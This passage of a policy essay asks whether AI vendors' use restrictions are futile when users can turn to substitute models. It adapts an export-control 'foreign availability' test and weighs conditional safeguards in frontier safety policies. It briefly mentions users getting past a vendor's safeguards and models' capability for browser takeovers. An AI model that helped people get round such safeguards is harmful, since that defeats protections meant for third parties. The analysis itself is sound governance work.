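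Restrictions required by law seem to solve the problem of users switching vendors, but the law may have gaps. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's past mobile phone location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it didn't think the ruling required a warrant for location data it bought commercially. If that interpretation is right, an "any lawful use" clause would allow a model to search such data for one person's movements. Amodei's concern about AI and surveillance is partly about such gaps.

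Rules on autonomous weapons leave even more to the government. A Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change it. The bills on military AI that members of Congress introduced in 2026 could create firmer limits if they become law.

Legal restrictions are also hard to enforce. Courts and inspectors usually act after a violation, and they may never learn about secret use. In Mali, for example, the rules requiring a court order didn't stop the consultant who built Lakana 360.

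Laws that restrict users probably work best against organisations that keep records and have to answer to independent courts. They do less against anonymous criminals and foreign spies, who are already willing to break laws against hacking. A vendor's filter can stop some of those people before they cause harm. For government use, a combination would be stronger, with Congress deciding what agencies may do and vendors' technical controls helping to prevent violations.

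### A test for futile restrictions

US export-control law has a formal way to examine the claim that buyers will simply go elsewhere. Under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, officials can find that a controlled product has "foreign availability". They have to establish four things:

1. The substitute is comparable in quality.
2. The country that the control targets can actually get it.
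3. It comes from outside the United States.
4. There is enough of it to make the control ineffective.

A company that wants the government to lift a control can submit evidence on these points, which is a better start than a general claim that somebody else will sell the product. For an AI vendor's restriction, the third question becomes whether the substitute comes from a source the restriction doesn't cover.

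The answer depends on the task, as these applications of the adapted test show:

| Restriction | Is the substitute good enough? | Can the refused user get it? | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's withdrawal, for the behaviour that alarmed officials | Yes; a Chinese model found the same flaws | Yes | Futile for that behaviour |
| Withholding Mythos, for the hardest browser attacks in July 2026 | No; Kimi K3 achieved no full takeovers | Yes, after its release | Not futile against people limited to open-weight models |
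| Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon | Probably, for at least some prohibited uses | Yes, after security approval | Mostly a short delay |
| The Kenyan user's ban from Claude | Yes, for rewriting posts | Yes | Probably futile unless it deterred the user |

To apply the test, people have to specify the substitute, the user and the date. A finding about Mythos in July might be wrong by October, once GLM-5.3 was available, and a finding about one group of users may not apply to another. For example, GPT-5.5 was a closer substitute for Mythos, but only for users who could get past OpenAI's safeguards.

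The test's main weakness for AI is that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. A restriction can still be useful if a substitute takes six months to arrive and defenders can use those months to repair software. The test also barely accounts for users who could switch but won't bother. A better version would also measure how much harm the restriction prevents before an adequate substitute arrives.

A finding that comparable products are available abroad doesn't automatically end an export control. The president can keep the control for national security reasons, and the government can negotiate with the other supplying countries to restrict their sales. In a 1996 executive order, President Clinton said that exporting encryption software could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. The government relaxed most of its controls on encryption exports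 in 2000.

The encryption case shows why the exception needs a time limit or regular review. Officials may have a good reason to keep a restriction while they seek agreement with other countries. But if those talks fail and good substitutes spread, the restriction mostly burdens the people who obey it.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

AI companies have also put the replacement argument into their own safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. The policy says of the stronger measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

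Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The new policy says that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers could set the pace of AI development, and responsible companies could lose their ability to do safety research. Under the new policy, Anthropic aims to follow the stronger recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

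Anthropic's policy doesn't allow it to drop every safeguard if a rival does. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that some commitments are still unconditional. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep classifiers, access controls and security protections at least as strong as its existing ones. Anthropic clarified in April that it can also pause development when the policy doesn't require it to.

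The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and the lesser protection it promises itself is larger for new weapons. It recommends that developers make it unlikely that even a well-funded team could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to extend its existing level of protection to more uses and help governments prepare, which could still reduce risk substantially.

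Other companies have used similar clauses. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to conclude that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep stronger protections than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* said that the company's adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them too.

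#### The case for conditional safeguards

These clauses make the most sense when a rival's model gives the same users the same dangerous ability. Keeping a strict filter would then prevent little harm but still block doctors, security staff and researchers. A company that paused its work might also have less influence over later models.

A vendor's promise to adopt stricter restrictions if its competitors do can help them cooperate, because it could create the trust that the two vendors in the earlier example needed. It would work better if an independent body decided whether each company had kept the agreement. Anthropic itself recommends outside oversight of all leading developers.

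#### The case against them

Companies could each relax their safeguards in response to the others. A vendor that is losing customers because of its safeguards might treat a weak rival model as an adequate substitute for its own, and use that to justify relaxing them. A third vendor could then cite both as a reason to do the same. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the developer it is responding to limits this process, but doesn't prevent a gradual decline in safeguards.

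The comparison can also mislead if the rival's model is less capable. For example, removing the best models' safeguards because Kimi K3 lacked them would have given attackers a large new advantage.

Adding another unguarded model can increase harm even when its abilities aren't new, because it may be cheaper, faster or easier to use. A company that wants to relax a safeguard should therefore measure what the users it now refuses would gain from its model, not just point to a competitor that refuses less. California's law can help outsiders notice the change, because a large developer has to publish and justify it, but the law doesn't require their agreement.

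In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes this as a reason to strengthen defences quickly. The prediction is also a reason to settle the standard for relaxing safeguards before a competitor's release creates pressure to relax them.

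### Models and developers beyond reach

None of these arrangements can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues call release a one-way decision because a developer can open a closed model later but can't take back weights it has released. The developer can publish a safer version, but users choose whether to install it. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but the order won't delete private copies.

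The law can still prohibit what someone does with a downloaded model, but the vendor can no longer notice the use, warn other companies or close the account. Trusted access has the same limit, because someone who can do the work with a downloaded model doesn't have to apply.

Developers outside a government's jurisdiction are a separate problem. The Frontier Model Forum's six members are all American, while several of the best open-weight models come from China. A Chinese company that sells in Europe has a reason to follow the EU's rules, but one that doesn't do business there has much less to lose by ignoring them, and Europeans can still download the open-weight models it releases.

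The best opportunity to restrict an open-weight model therefore comes before its release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers take precautions at lower levels of dangerous ability than they would for a hosted model, because developers can't rely on filters or monitoring after release. Z.ai helped write this advice, which shows that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts the principle. The advice would reduce the supply of dangerous substitutes only if Z.ai and its competitors held back some models they could otherwise release.
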